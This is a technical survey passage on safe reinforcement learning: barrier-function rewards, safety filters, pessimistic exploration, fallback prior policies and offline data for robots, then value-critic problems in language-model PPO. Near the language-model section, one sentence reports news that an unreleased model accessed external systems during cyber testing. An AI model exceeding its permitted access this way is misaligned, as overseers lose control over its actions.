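*Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), builds a similar condition into the reward. The method starts from a linear model of the robot, which can be crude. A program uses this model to compute a simple controller and an ellipsoid of safe states, in which V(s) = sᵀPs is at most 1. The robot's action is the sum of the controller's action and a neural network's. The controller guides the robot from the first step, while the network learns to make up for what the linear model omits.

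The program chooses P and the controller so that, according to the linear model, the controller alone shrinks V to at most ρV at each step, where ρ is below 1. The safety part of the reward is this predicted V minus the V that actually follows. If it is at least ρ − 1 at every step, then

V(s_{t+1}) ≤ ρV(s_t) + 1 − ρ ≤ 1,

and the robot stays in the ellipsoid. With h = 1 − V, this is the barrier condition above for α = 1 − ρ.

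However, nothing enforces the condition during training. An untrained network can add an action that raises V too far, so the theorem does not guarantee safety in the first epochs. Cao and colleagues found that the condition held in the final training episode on a cart-pole task, in which a moving cart balances a pole. They acknowledge that confirming it in general would require testing throughout the ellipsoid.

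After training, the policies that combined a controller with a learned policy were safer than either alone. On the cart-pole, where the linear model ignored friction, the combined policy kept the system inside the ellipsoid after 75,000 training steps. The controller alone and a purely learned policy did so from far fewer starting states. With a four-legged robot on snowy and wet roads, the combined policy met the safety limits in all four tests after a million training steps, while a purely learned policy violated them in all four after ten million. These tests do not show how often the systems broke the limits during training.

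### Margins that shrink with data

The car's engineers began with a fixed range of 4 to 6 m/s². A Gaussian process can narrow such a range as data arrive. For an input x, it predicts a mean and a variance,

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + σ_ε² I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ_ε² I)⁻¹ k.

Here y lists the recorded outcomes relative to a prior guess, and σ_ε² is the variance of the noise. The kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar the outcomes at two inputs should be. K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of recorded inputs, and the vector k contains its values between x and each recorded input. The variance is its prior value k(x, x) minus the amount that the data explain.

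Suppose the prior guess for the car's deceleration is 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that two standard deviations give the original range. Each braking test has a measurement error of 0.5. If the tests average 5, the margin shrinks like this:

| Braking tests | Standard deviation | Lowest plausible deceleration | Distance to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 12.5 m |
| 1 | 0.35 | 4.3 | 11.6 m |
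| 9 | 0.16 | 4.7 | 10.7 m |
| 99 | 0.05 | 4.9 | 10.2 m |

The car's tests apply fully only to the conditions in which it ran them. If the kernel gives wet and dry roads a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited tests on dry roads cannot reduce the distance for a wet road below 12.1 metres.

If the true deceleration is 3 and every test measures exactly that, the distance rises to 15.2 metres after one test and reaches the necessary 16.7 metres after three. The data correct the prior, but the car could crash before they do, so it should run the first tests far from any wall.

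A program can also train an ensemble of neural networks to predict the motion and use their disagreement as σ. This method can handle more data and more inputs, but it has the same weaknesses as an ensemble of critics.

### Planning a way back

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for h over all safe states. Before each action, it checks that the system could afterwards follow a safe plan into a terminal set, a region where a backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The terminal set is needed because a short plan can end before an unavoidable collision. Under full braking from 10 m/s, the car travels 8 metres in the first second, so a one-second plan that starts 9 metres from the wall contains no collision, even though the car cannot stop in time.

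Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) combined this idea with an ensemble in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*. At each step, their filter looks for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. Five neural networks predict where the sequence leads, and the filter surrounds each predicted path with a tube that allows for error. All five tubes must stay within the limits and end in the terminal set, so the plan is safe if at least one tube contains the real path. When the filter finds no such sequence, the robot continues with its previous plan, which already leads to the terminal set.

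The networks need data before training starts. Gronauer and colleagues collected 8,000 steps per task with a simple, safe controller, which takes less than three minutes on a machine that makes 50 decisions per second. Two of the competing methods instead received data that deliberately included violations.

On four simulated tasks, from a pendulum with two state variables to a drone with 12, the filter led to far fewer training violations than most of the competing methods. Its final reward was slightly below that of TRPO-Lagrangian, the best competitor on reward. The networks already had safe data, but adding a physical model whose parameters were wrong by 20 per cent cut violations by roughly another factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and almost zero on the drone, without reducing reward.

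On most tasks, the filter failed to find a plan in at most 2 per cent of steps, but in the worst case on a two-jointed arm it failed in about 39 per cent. If it fails for as many steps in a row as the plan is long, the previous plan runs out. The program then turns the limits into heavy penalties, and the guarantee no longer holds. On the pendulum, longer plans led to more violations on average, possibly because prediction errors build up. Gronauer and colleagues also report only the best settings they found for each algorithm. An engineer who tuned a physical robot this way would also have to count the violations from the rejected settings.

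The unmodified method does not fit the wheeled robot's task. It requires a convex set of permitted states, meaning that the straight line between any two of them is also permitted, but a line between two points on opposite sides of a round hazard crosses the hazard. The terminal set has a similar problem. The program estimates it as the smallest convex region around all states from which it has found a plan, and that region could include a hazard that lies between them.

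### Optimism about information, pessimism about cost

A filter on its own does not make the agent collect the data that would shrink its margins. *ACTSAFE*, by As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), presents an algorithm that explores for this purpose. ActSafe keeps every model of the dynamics that is consistent with the data and judges a policy's cost by the worst of them:

P(π) = max_f J_C(π, f).

Like SWEET, it first explores without reward and pursues reward only after a set number of episodes. While exploring, it runs the provably safe policy whose predictions are most uncertain, measuring each policy's uncertainty under the model that makes it largest. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never test policies at the edge of the safe set, and then it could not prove that better policies beyond the edge are safe.

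With high probability, every policy that ActSafe runs satisfies the constraint. The proof assumes a starting set of safe policies, a known cost function, and dynamics smooth enough for a Gaussian process to give valid margins. ActSafe expands the set in small steps, adding a policy π if P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d for some π′ already in the set, where D bounds how much the two policies' costs can differ.

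For episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, D can be very large. If π′ has a pessimistic cost 15 below the limit, π may change the robot's next position or speed by only about 0.000015 standard deviations of the random noise at each step. The formula for the number of exploratory episodes also contains the sixth power of the episode length, which is 10^18 here. The theorem proves that safe exploration is possible in continuous problems, but it gives no practical estimate of how long it takes.

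As and colleagues concede that this version is difficult to implement, and their working version requires only that the pessimistic cost P(π) be at most d. With a Gaussian process, ActSafe explored a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes each without incurring any cost. The same algorithm without pessimism was unsafe, so the margin clearly mattered here. An exploration method with no constraint was also unsafe. Both methods reached a higher final reward than ActSafe.

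The second set of experiments used the Point robot in Safety Gym with camera images, a cost limit of 25 and five million training steps. An ensemble of neural models replaced the Gaussian process, and ActSafe added a multiple of their disagreement to the cost, much as CAP does. ActSafe had far lower costs than CPO and two other methods designed for camera input, and slightly less reward than one of them.

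However, every method first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps, in which the program collected data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. That is as long as the wheeled robot's first ten epochs. At 60 unsafe steps per episode, as in the earlier example of an untrained policy, the warm-up would include 12,000 unsafe steps. As and colleagues compare it to data collection under supervision. The comparison between methods is fair, but it leaves out the period when data are scarcest.

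In another test, As and colleagues replaced the warm-up with a simulator. After the agent had trained for 300,000 steps, they changed the motor gearing and the damping of the floor. Without pessimism and an optimiser that penalises policies as they approach the limit, the agent sometimes became unsafe after the change. Using a simulator is more useful for a physical robot because the early violations happen in simulation, but the robot's safety depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

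### A model trained in advance

Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) went further in this direction with *CAPSULE*, which finishes training the dynamics model before the agent takes its first step. An ensemble learns from a million recorded transitions and does not change afterwards. Each member predicts the change in state as f(s) + g(s)a, which is linear in the action, so the filter can solve a quadratic program. It requires

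h(s + f̄(s) + ḡ(s)a − pσ̄(s)) ≥ (1 − α) h(s) − ε.

The bars mark averages over the ensemble, σ̄ is the predicted noise, and p sets the confidence level. The slack ε is zero whenever some action satisfies the barrier condition. Otherwise, the filter relaxes the condition as little as possible, at a heavy penalty. Another network learns to predict the filter's corrections, so the filter has less to correct over time.

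Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three simulated robots with speed limits, using a million training steps and five random seeds. CAPSULE broke the limits less often than PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on all three robots. Its rewards were similar to theirs, although TRPO-Lagrangian got higher rewards on two robots by breaking the limit.

This is promising but weak evidence about early training. Narava and colleagues counted violations in ten evaluation episodes after each update. As in MICE's speed-limit tests, an untrained robot is usually too slow to break the limit. CAPSULE also had a million transitions that the other methods lacked. If any of those transitions came from unsafe driving, the count omits those violations.

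The margin itself is doubtful because, like CAP's on HalfCheetah, it accounts only for the noise that the models predict, not for the disagreement between them. If five models predict speeds of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, each with a noise of 0.1, the formula allows for speeds between 1.8 and 2.2 at 95 per cent confidence. The action could therefore be accepted under a limit of 2.4, even though two models predict a violation. Gronauer and colleagues' filter would reject the action.

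The published formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state. With a speed limit, this lowers the predicted speed, so a program that used the formula as written would allow higher speeds with the margin than without it. Since the model stays fixed, new data cannot correct either fault or shrink the margin.

### When an assumption fails

Most of these guarantees assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its margins contain the true outcome as often as they should. ActSafe's theorem requires this for all states at once. If the true motion falls outside the margin, the theorem does not limit the cost, just as the car's calculation did not limit its crash speed. Held-out data from a cautious controller can test the margins only in the states that controller visits. An agent that gets more reward by driving close to the limit will soon spend much of its time at the edge of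 that region, where errors do the most damage.

If the safe starting set contains an unsafe policy, ActSafe may run that policy in the first episode, and later proofs that build on the set are also invalid. If the set is empty, the agent has no policy it may run, which is why the camera experiments needed a warm-up. If the set is valid but small, the agent stays safe but may never reach the best policy, because ActSafe is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy only among those it can reach by small, provably safe steps. The set is also hard to expand when the system starts near instability. On the cart-pole, Gronauer and colleagues found that expansion quickly led to states from which the controller could not yet recover the pole.

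Both barrier functions and ActSafe's theorem take the constraint as given. If a sensor misses a hazard, the filter leaves it out when computing the braking distance, even if the dynamics model is correct. Engineers who know the sensor's range can allow for it by limiting the speed. A car that detects obstacles only up to 10 metres ahead and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop before hitting a stationary one at speeds up to 8.9 m/s. An agent that has to learn the constraint from recorded costs must still learn from violations, even if it knows its own dynamics well.

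In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) point out that safety may not depend on a robot's state alone when it sees only part of its surroundings. Their planner predicts future sensor readings and bounds the probability of a collision over a limited number of steps. They tested it on a fixed-wing aircraft with a depth camera. The planner is built around a policy that has already been trained, so it protects the robot during deployment but not during learning. Because the bound applies to each plan separately, risk can also build up over a flight. If each of 100 successive stretches of flight had an independent 1 per cent chance of a collision, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent.

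The problem also has to be small enough to compute. A standard Gaussian process stores a similarity for every pair of data points, so the wheeled robot's first batch alone requires 400 million entries. In Gronauer and colleagues' filter, computing time grows with the cube of the combined number of states, actions and constraints. Going from the drone's 16 states and actions to the wheeled robot's 74 would multiply it by about 100, even with no added constraints. Gronauer and colleagues limited each hidden layer to at most 20 units and constrained no more than two state variables.

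When a problem is too large, researchers usually switch to neural ensembles and hand-tuned margins. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, did this for camera images. The policy in those experiments had 750,000 parameters, far more than earlier methods with safety proofs could handle, but ActSafe's own proof does not cover it.

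## Starting from an earlier policy or earlier data

Many engineers training a robot already have a working controller or recordings of earlier robots that failed. Either can help in the first epoch, when the agent has learned nothing that could prevent a violation. The controller can serve as the safe baseline policy that most zero-violation theorems require, and engineers can use the recorded failures to train a cost critic before the robot moves.

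### A critic trained on recorded violations

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divided the agent into two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores the constraint, while the recovery policy only tries to avoid violations. A safety critic determines which of them acts. It estimates

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the episode, so Q_risk is a discounted probability of a future violation. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If Q_risk for that action exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy chooses an action instead.

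The discount factor γ_risk and the threshold ε determine how early this happens. On a physical robot, γ_risk was 0.55 and ε was 0.05. A violation that is sure to occur in five steps then has a value of 0.0503, just above the threshold, while one six steps away has a value of 0.028. The recovery policy therefore has about five steps to prevent a violation that is otherwise sure to occur, and only three if the chance of a violation is one half. A higher γ_risk gives an earlier warning, but if it is too high, the estimates no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

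The program first trains the safety critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations, then keeps updating both once the robot starts to act. When the recovery policy takes over, the program stores the result under the action that the task policy proposed. For example, if the task policy proposes driving on and the recovery policy turns the robot away, the program records the detour as the result of driving on. If the detour earns less reward, the task policy stops proposing that action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. GenSafe's filter doesn't relabel actions, so its agent can keep proposing dangerous ones. Even with relabelling, the task policy learns only that an action causes a detour, and it may still need the recovery policy after training.

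Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical research robot, which had to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. They compared algorithms by the ratio of successes to violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the physical robot, with three runs per algorithm. Because the ratio combines skill and safety, 99 successes with nine violations score the same as nine successes with none. Recovery RL also compared well when successes and violations were counted separately, and it was generally among the safest methods.

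Without pretraining, the agent did much worse on a task in which a gripper lifts one block without toppling others. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining hurt performance far less. The full data set for this task had 20,000 transitions, 363 of them with violations, but 1,000 transitions were enough for good performance. If the smaller set had the same share of violations, it contained only about 18.

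The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. In the block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95 per cent of them, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed. On the surgical robot, which worked from camera images, the recovery policy was not in control at any violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn, but the critic would not have triggered a call for the violations on the surgical robot.

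### Falling back on a prior policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a complete earlier policy as the fallback. This prior policy must be safe but may be slow, and it can come from a simulator or from offline data. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy explore and returns control to the prior policy when the predicted cost becomes too high.

Before each action, the program computes

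Φ = (discounted cost so far) + γ^t Q_n(s_t, a_t).

Q_n is a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. The program computes it with a learned dynamics model and adds λσ_n to the cost of every step, where σ_n is the model's uncertainty. If Φ is below the limit d, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the prior policy's action.

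Suppose the wheeled robot has a limit of 2.5 on its discounted cost and has accumulated 1.2 after 50 steps. Since γ^50 is 0.605, the forecast for the remaining steps must be below 1.3/0.605, or 2.15. If the model predicts a cost of 1.5 and adds 0.8 for uncertainty, the forecast is 2.3 and the prior policy takes over. Once more data have reduced the uncertainty term to 0.4, the forecast is 1.9 and the new policy may take the same action.

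This design avoids one of the main difficulties of early training. PPO-Lagrangian's critic must predict the cost of a policy that changes after every batch, whereas Q_n always predicts the cost of the same prior. Old data therefore remain useful, and Q_n does not become outdated even if the new policy changes completely.

### Why simulated episodes end at the takeover

The new policy trains inside the learned model, where violations do no harm. SOOPER ends a simulated episode where the prior would take over, and gives the agent a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the prior would earn from that state. If the new policy only maximised reward in the model, it would learn to drive through hazards, and the prior would have to interrupt it on every real trip.

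Suppose the prior's usual route earns 8. A shortcut through a hazard would earn 20, but the prior takes over after the robot has earned 3 and collects another 6, for a total of 9. A safe route that the prior hasn't learned earns 12. With early endings, the agent compares 8, 9 and 12 and learns the safe route. Without them, it prefers the shortcut because the model predicts 20, although the real robot gets 9 each time.

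The constraint is now part of the simulated environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy without a Lagrange multiplier. On a cart-pole and a simulated race car, the prior took over less often as training went on. A version that did not end episodes early continued to incur high costs.

SOOPER is optimistic about exploration. In the model, the agent earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, equal to

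(γ^t λ_explore + √(γ^t) λ_expand) σ_n.

The first term encourages the agent to seek reward, and the second encourages it to collect data that will lower the cautious forecasts, which gives the new policy more freedom. The second term's factor shrinks more slowly, and after 200 steps at γ = 0.99 it is 0.37, compared with 0.13 for the first. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER pursues its task while it explores, so its theory can also bound the reward lost during training.

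### What SOOPER's guarantee assumes

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most d in every episode. Over N episodes, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy is at most on the order of Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ measures how much can be learned about the dynamics from the data. Γ must grow more slowly than N^(1/7) for this bound to guarantee that the average loss per episode approaches zero.

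The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a model whose margins contain the true dynamics, and costs that change smoothly at a known rate. It doesn't cover the wheeled robot, whose 0-or-1 cost is not smooth. The proof also requires a very large uncertainty penalty. For a robot with 72 inputs, γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, the formula gives a λ of at least 940/σ if its confidence factor is 1 or more, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The model's uncertainty would have to average less than 0.00003σ for the penalties alone to stay below 2.5. In the experiments, the researchers choose λ themselves.

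The assumption about the prior is also demanding, because it requires that in every state the prior's expected cost be no higher than that of the best safe policy. A controller that has driven slowly for years may be safe in every state it normally reaches, yet unable to stop a robot that another policy has accelerated towards a wall. A good model would predict the crash and trigger an earlier takeover, but it would have to predict the prior's behaviour without any direct record of it, because the prior has never driven in such states.

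### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained priors for five simulated tasks with altered physics, then continued training under the true physics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, another method with a fallback policy, and with two standard methods for constrained problems. All methods started from the same priors. SOOPER kept its cost within the limit throughout training on every task, and its final reward was at least as high as that of the other methods that stayed within the limit. The reported costs are averages over 128 episodes, with five random seeds, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

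In another test, the prior came entirely from offline data for the Point robot's goal task. SOOPER again improved on the prior safely and outperformed the competing methods. The data set had two million transitions, as many as the wheeled robot would collect in 100 epochs, so data was not scarce in this test.

The strongest evidence comes from a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions per second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safety constraint counted each collision with a tyre by the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for little. In five runs starting from a prior policy trained in a physics simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout training. In a second experiment, the researchers used the simulator-trained policy to collect 25,000 real transitions, or about ten minutes of driving, and trained a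 new prior on them. SOOPER also improved this prior without exceeding the limit.

The prior also helped the new policy learn its task. When Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal, a policy that started from random weights failed to converge in 200 episodes, even with the prior as a fallback. A policy that started as a copy of the prior succeeded. When the fallback was a hand-written braking rule instead, the copied policy stayed safe but learned more slowly.

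SOOPER also stayed within the limit with random errors of up to 0.25 added to its actions, which range from −1 to 1, although the priors had trained without such errors. It worked with three priors that differed in how cautious they were, but all three were safe, so these tests don't show how much damage an unsafe prior would cause.

### Fine-tuning through a world model

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, start with offline data and use a world model, a network that compresses camera images and predicts what will happen next, including rewards and costs. The agent trains partly on these predictions. To avoid relying on value estimates for unfamiliar actions, FOSP's offline training imitates recorded actions and gives each one the weight

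w = u exp(β₁ A_R) + (1 − u) exp(−β₂ A_C),

where u is the estimated probability of avoiding violations from the current state and β₁ and β₂ are fixed settings. When u is near 1, the agent mainly imitates actions with a high reward advantage. When u is near zero, it mainly imitates those with a low cost advantage.

Before fine-tuning, FOSP freezes the earlier policy and creates a second one that can keep learning. Both policies propose an action at every step, and FOSP picks one at random, giving a higher probability to the action with more predicted reward and less predicted cost. Unlike SOOPER, FOSP sets no limit that a proposed action must satisfy.

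The preference may also be very weak. The program scales predicted reward and cost by their maximum values and divides the difference by a temperature, which is 10 in the published settings. If both scaled values are between 0 and 1, the best possible action has at most a 55 per cent chance of being chosen over the worst, although the software may apply the setting differently.

The simulated tests used five camera-based tasks and five random seeds. The table compares FOSP with SafeDreamer, a world-model method with a Lagrange multiplier, on four of the tasks. Each cell gives the value after offline training, followed by the value after 500,000 steps of fine-tuning.

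| Task | FOSP reward | FOSP cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal level 1 | 18.7 → 21.5 | 1.4 → 0.2 | 12.7 → 19.2 | 1.5 → 0.02 |
| Point, push level 1 | 4.0 → 13.2 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 1.3 → 10.3 | 17.8 → 0.12 |
| Point, goal level 2 | 8.1 → 13.5 | 7.5 → 0.23 | 3.6 → 12.7 | 8.6 → 0.3 |
| Car, goal level 2 | 10.1 → 14.5 | 1.6 → 0.07 | 6.9 → 9.8 | 0.7 → 0.09 |

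FOSP's main advantage on these tasks was higher reward, since both methods ended with very low costs. In the same work, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost averaged 27.7, but the comparison followed Ray and colleagues' protocol, which sets a cost limit of 25, so PPO-Lagrangian was not trained to reduce cost to zero.

The results on a physical robot arm are much less reassuring. Cao, Xin and colleagues trained the arm offline to reach a target without touching obstacles, then fine-tuned it on three tasks that changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles. In 20 tests per task at each stage, the arm hit an obstacle in 50 to 60 per cent of tests before fine-tuning, 40 to 45 per cent during it and 20 to 30 per cent afterwards. Across the three tasks, fine-tuning reduced collisions from 32 in 60 tests to 14 in 60, but these rates still contradict the claim in the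 paper's appendix that FOSP can learn with zero violations.

### A good policy with a poor critic

Training can degrade a good starting policy. Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus (2022), in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with TD3, an algorithm that, like SAC, reuses stored data. They copied only the trained policy into a new agent and let it act for 50,000 steps while a new critic learned from the results. When policy updates began, the reward fell sharply in most runs and took about 500,000 iterations to recover.

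The 50,000 steps came from one good policy with a little added noise, so they contained almost no information about other actions. Wexler and colleagues compared the new critic's value for the policy's own action with its values for randomly altered versions of that action. On HalfCheetah, with a strong starting policy, the new critic ranked the policy's own action at the 52nd percentile on average, which means it gave almost half of the altered actions higher values. The original critic, which had been trained on many poor actions, ranked the policy's own action at the 95th percentile.

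TD3 changes the policy in the direction that increases the critic's value estimates, so the first updates moved it towards actions that the robot had never tried. These actions led to unfamiliar states, where the critic could not guide the policy back. Loading the original critic or its stored data along with the policy reduced the drop in performance.

Wexler and colleagues did not see this collapse with PPO or two other algorithms that train only on fresh data. PPO evaluates actions the robot has taken and limits how far each update moves the policy, which may explain the difference. PPO-Lagrangian should therefore be less vulnerable than the Lagrangian version of SAC.

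All of these experiments concern reward. Training a new cost critic may be even harder. If a safe prior drives for 20 episodes without entering a hazard, a critic that predicts zero cost everywhere fits the data perfectly, so the first policy updates include no penalty for steering into one. More episodes with the same prior won't correct this error. Correcting it requires recorded violations, a simulator or a rule that treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous.

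Wexler and colleagues' remedy mixes reinforcement learning with imitation of the original policy. The weight on reinforcement learning depends on the percentile at which the critic ranks the policy's own actions. In one published setting, the weight is 0.0001 at the 50th percentile, 0.01 at the 75th and 1 at the 100th. On HalfCheetah with the strong policy, the lowest reward during training was 7,393, compared with −1,084 for an ordinary warm start. The highest reward was slightly lower, at 10,875 against 11,381. Because the method uses the critic's own rankings to gauge the critic's reliability, a critic that wrongly ranks the policy's actions high would remove the protection too early.

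### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Newer algorithms still have this problem. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, found that many methods for moving from offline to online training either lose performance at first or learn slowly. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with IQL, a common offline algorithm, lowered the average reward in almost all environments. When the researchers extended training on Hopper, a one-legged robot, to a million steps, reward fell drastically and then rose above its starting level. The final result alone would not show this drop, which on a physical robot could mean many falls.

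*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes such failures to growing errors on the offline data and diverging value estimates. It classifies problems by whether the pretrained policy performs better or worse than the recorded data.

One approach is to train the critic before changing the policy. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an additional value function on the offline policy, so that the new function's random initial estimates do not disrupt the first updates. *FORCE* (2026) collects a small batch with the current policy, adds it to the offline data and trains a conservative critic on the mixture. Wexler and colleagues' agents also collected data before their first update and still collapsed, so new data from the current policy are not always enough. FORCE may avoid this collapse because its offline data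 and conservative training give the critic some basis for ranking actions other than the current policy's.

Wang and colleagues instead control how much the agent explores, starting close to the offline policy and allowing more exploration as measured performance permits. An engineer could use measured cost in the same way, but an average over 20 episodes is a noisy signal for deciding when to relax a safety restriction.

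### Training in simulation first

Where a good simulator exists, the untrained policy can take its first 20,000 steps there without causing harm. The simulator can also run as many episodes as it takes to train the cost critic, including thousands of hazard crossings. The engineer can then transfer the critic together with the policy, so that training on the real robot doesn't start with a critic that was never trained on violations.

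The remaining risk comes from differences between the simulator and reality. SOOPER's theory requires a known upper limit on the size of these differences for every state and action. For their simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained priors on many versions of the physics and penalised actions whose results differed between versions. This covers only the variations that the engineers included, so a wet road outside the range they chose could still cause a crash, as in the earlier braking example.

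The race car shows that a simulator can be wrong in some respects and still produce a useful prior. The car's hardware had delays in both steering and position measurements. At 3 metres per second, a car moves 15 centimetres during a delay of 0.05 seconds, or three decisions. The successful runs show that the prior was cautious enough for this track, car and set of obstacles, but another surface or a higher speed would need a new test.

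Real tests before training can reduce the uncertainty, but they take time and carry risk. Suppose costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 40, as in the earlier example. If the prior's true average cost is 10, an engineer needs about 20 episodes for an even chance of confirming, at 95 per cent confidence, that the average is below 25. If the true average is 20, this takes about 170 episodes. A more cautious prior therefore takes fewer test episodes to approve, even if it earns less reward.

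These tests start the prior policy from its usual starting states, so they do not show whether it can take over safely while another policy is exploring. To test that, an engineer would have to run the new policy for a while and then hand control to the prior policy, with a supervisor or emergency stop ready in case the prior policy fails.

### Violations that happened before training

Offline data can make a training run look safer because the violations happened earlier, when the data was collected. The table lists the number of violations in some of the data sets.

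| Data set | Recorded steps | Violations | How the data arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL, surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 steps | A program steered the robot towards the nearest obstacle |
| Recovery RL, simulated camera maze | 20,000 | 3,466 steps | A program steered the agent into walls |
| Recovery RL, simulated block lifting | 20,000 | 363 steps | A noisy controller approached the blocks |
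| FOSP, physical arm | 16,000 | 50 of 200 trajectories | A person controlled the arm remotely |

On the surgical robot, 10.8 per cent of the recorded steps involved a violation, more than four times the share for a wheeled robot that exactly meets its usual limit. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data breaks the constraint, but argue that people can supervise the process, so the robot has fewer uncontrolled violations later. This is reasonable if the deliberate collisions are slow and the obstacles are cheap, but it is not an option when a single violation could injure someone or destroy the robot.

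Leaving violations out of the data can make the policy less safe. When Cao, Xin and colleagues used mostly safe data, FOSP's policy earned high rewards but often broke the constraint. With mostly unsafe data, it became too cautious to explore. They attribute both results to inaccurate cost predictions by a world model trained on unbalanced data. Their simulated data sets therefore combined 200 trajectories each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. The unsafe policy had trained for 1.5 million steps without regard to cost, and FOSP's results omit the violations from that training.

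A fair comparison should add these earlier violations to those that occur during training. Most of the methods that Thananjeyan and colleagues tested used the same offline data, so the addition doesn't change how those methods rank against each other. But the unconstrained algorithm did not use the data, and neither did the algorithm that subtracted a fixed penalty, which ran only in simulation. On the surgical robot, Recovery RL therefore starts with 649 more violating steps than the unconstrained algorithm. If ten robots learned from the same data, each would account for about 65 of those steps.

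A prior policy's history may also be unrecorded. Years of safe operation by a rule-based controller are evidence that it is safe on the real system, at least in the conditions it has encountered. A policy trained in a simulator depends on the range of physical parameters its engineers chose, and one trained on offline data depends on someone's judgement that the data was sufficient. SOOPER's theorem assumes that the prior policy is safe, so someone has to establish this before the first episode and is responsible if they are wrong.

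## Language models: a trained policy with an untrained value function

A language model starts reinforcement learning as a competent policy, because pretraining on text and fine-tuning on example answers have already taught it to write fluently and often correctly. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward usually arrives only after the last token. The value function starts untrained, and its early errors can spoil a policy that worked before reinforcement learning began.

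Safety violations during training usually matter less for a language model than for a robot, because an unsafe answer goes to a scoring program and no user reads it. They matter more when the model can act on other computers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

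### A critic copied from a reward model

Developers often create the critic by copying a reward model, a network that scores finished answers. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO with such a critic failed on mathematics problems that need long reasoning. As soon as training started, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward came from a program that checked only the final result, so it did not favor shorter answers.

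They traced the failure to copying the critic from the reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers, and it tends to score unfinished answers lower the earlier they stop. A critic should instead predict, at every token, the reward the finished answer will receive. The copied critic's predictions rise as the answer grows, so almost every token looks better than expected.

PPO adds up these false gains from each token onward, giving each gain w times the weight of the one before. (Most papers call w λ, but it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier.) Suppose the predicted value rises by 0.01 per token and w is 0.95, the usual setting. The false advantage is then 0.01 for a token with one gain left to add, 0.08 with ten and 0.20 with a hundred. The updates therefore favour early tokens over late ones, which Yuan and colleagues identify as the cause of the shorter answers.

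A second error develops during training because, for most of a long answer, bootstrapping trains the critic almost entirely on its own estimates. At w = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.006 in the critic's target for a token 100 places earlier.

### Training the critic before the policy moves

VC-PPO, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, trains the critic first:

1. Freeze the policy and let it write answers.
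2. Train the critic to predict the rewards those answers receive. This uses w = 1, so the target contains no estimates.
3. Save the critic once its loss has settled, and start PPO with it.

The critic keeps w = 1 during PPO, while the policy update uses a smaller w to reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage of problems solved per attempt. GRPO is a method without a critic.

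| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO without separate weights | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

The score of 29.4 matches that of a run with w = 1 in both places, so the benefit seems to come from a less noisy policy update rather than a better target for the critic.

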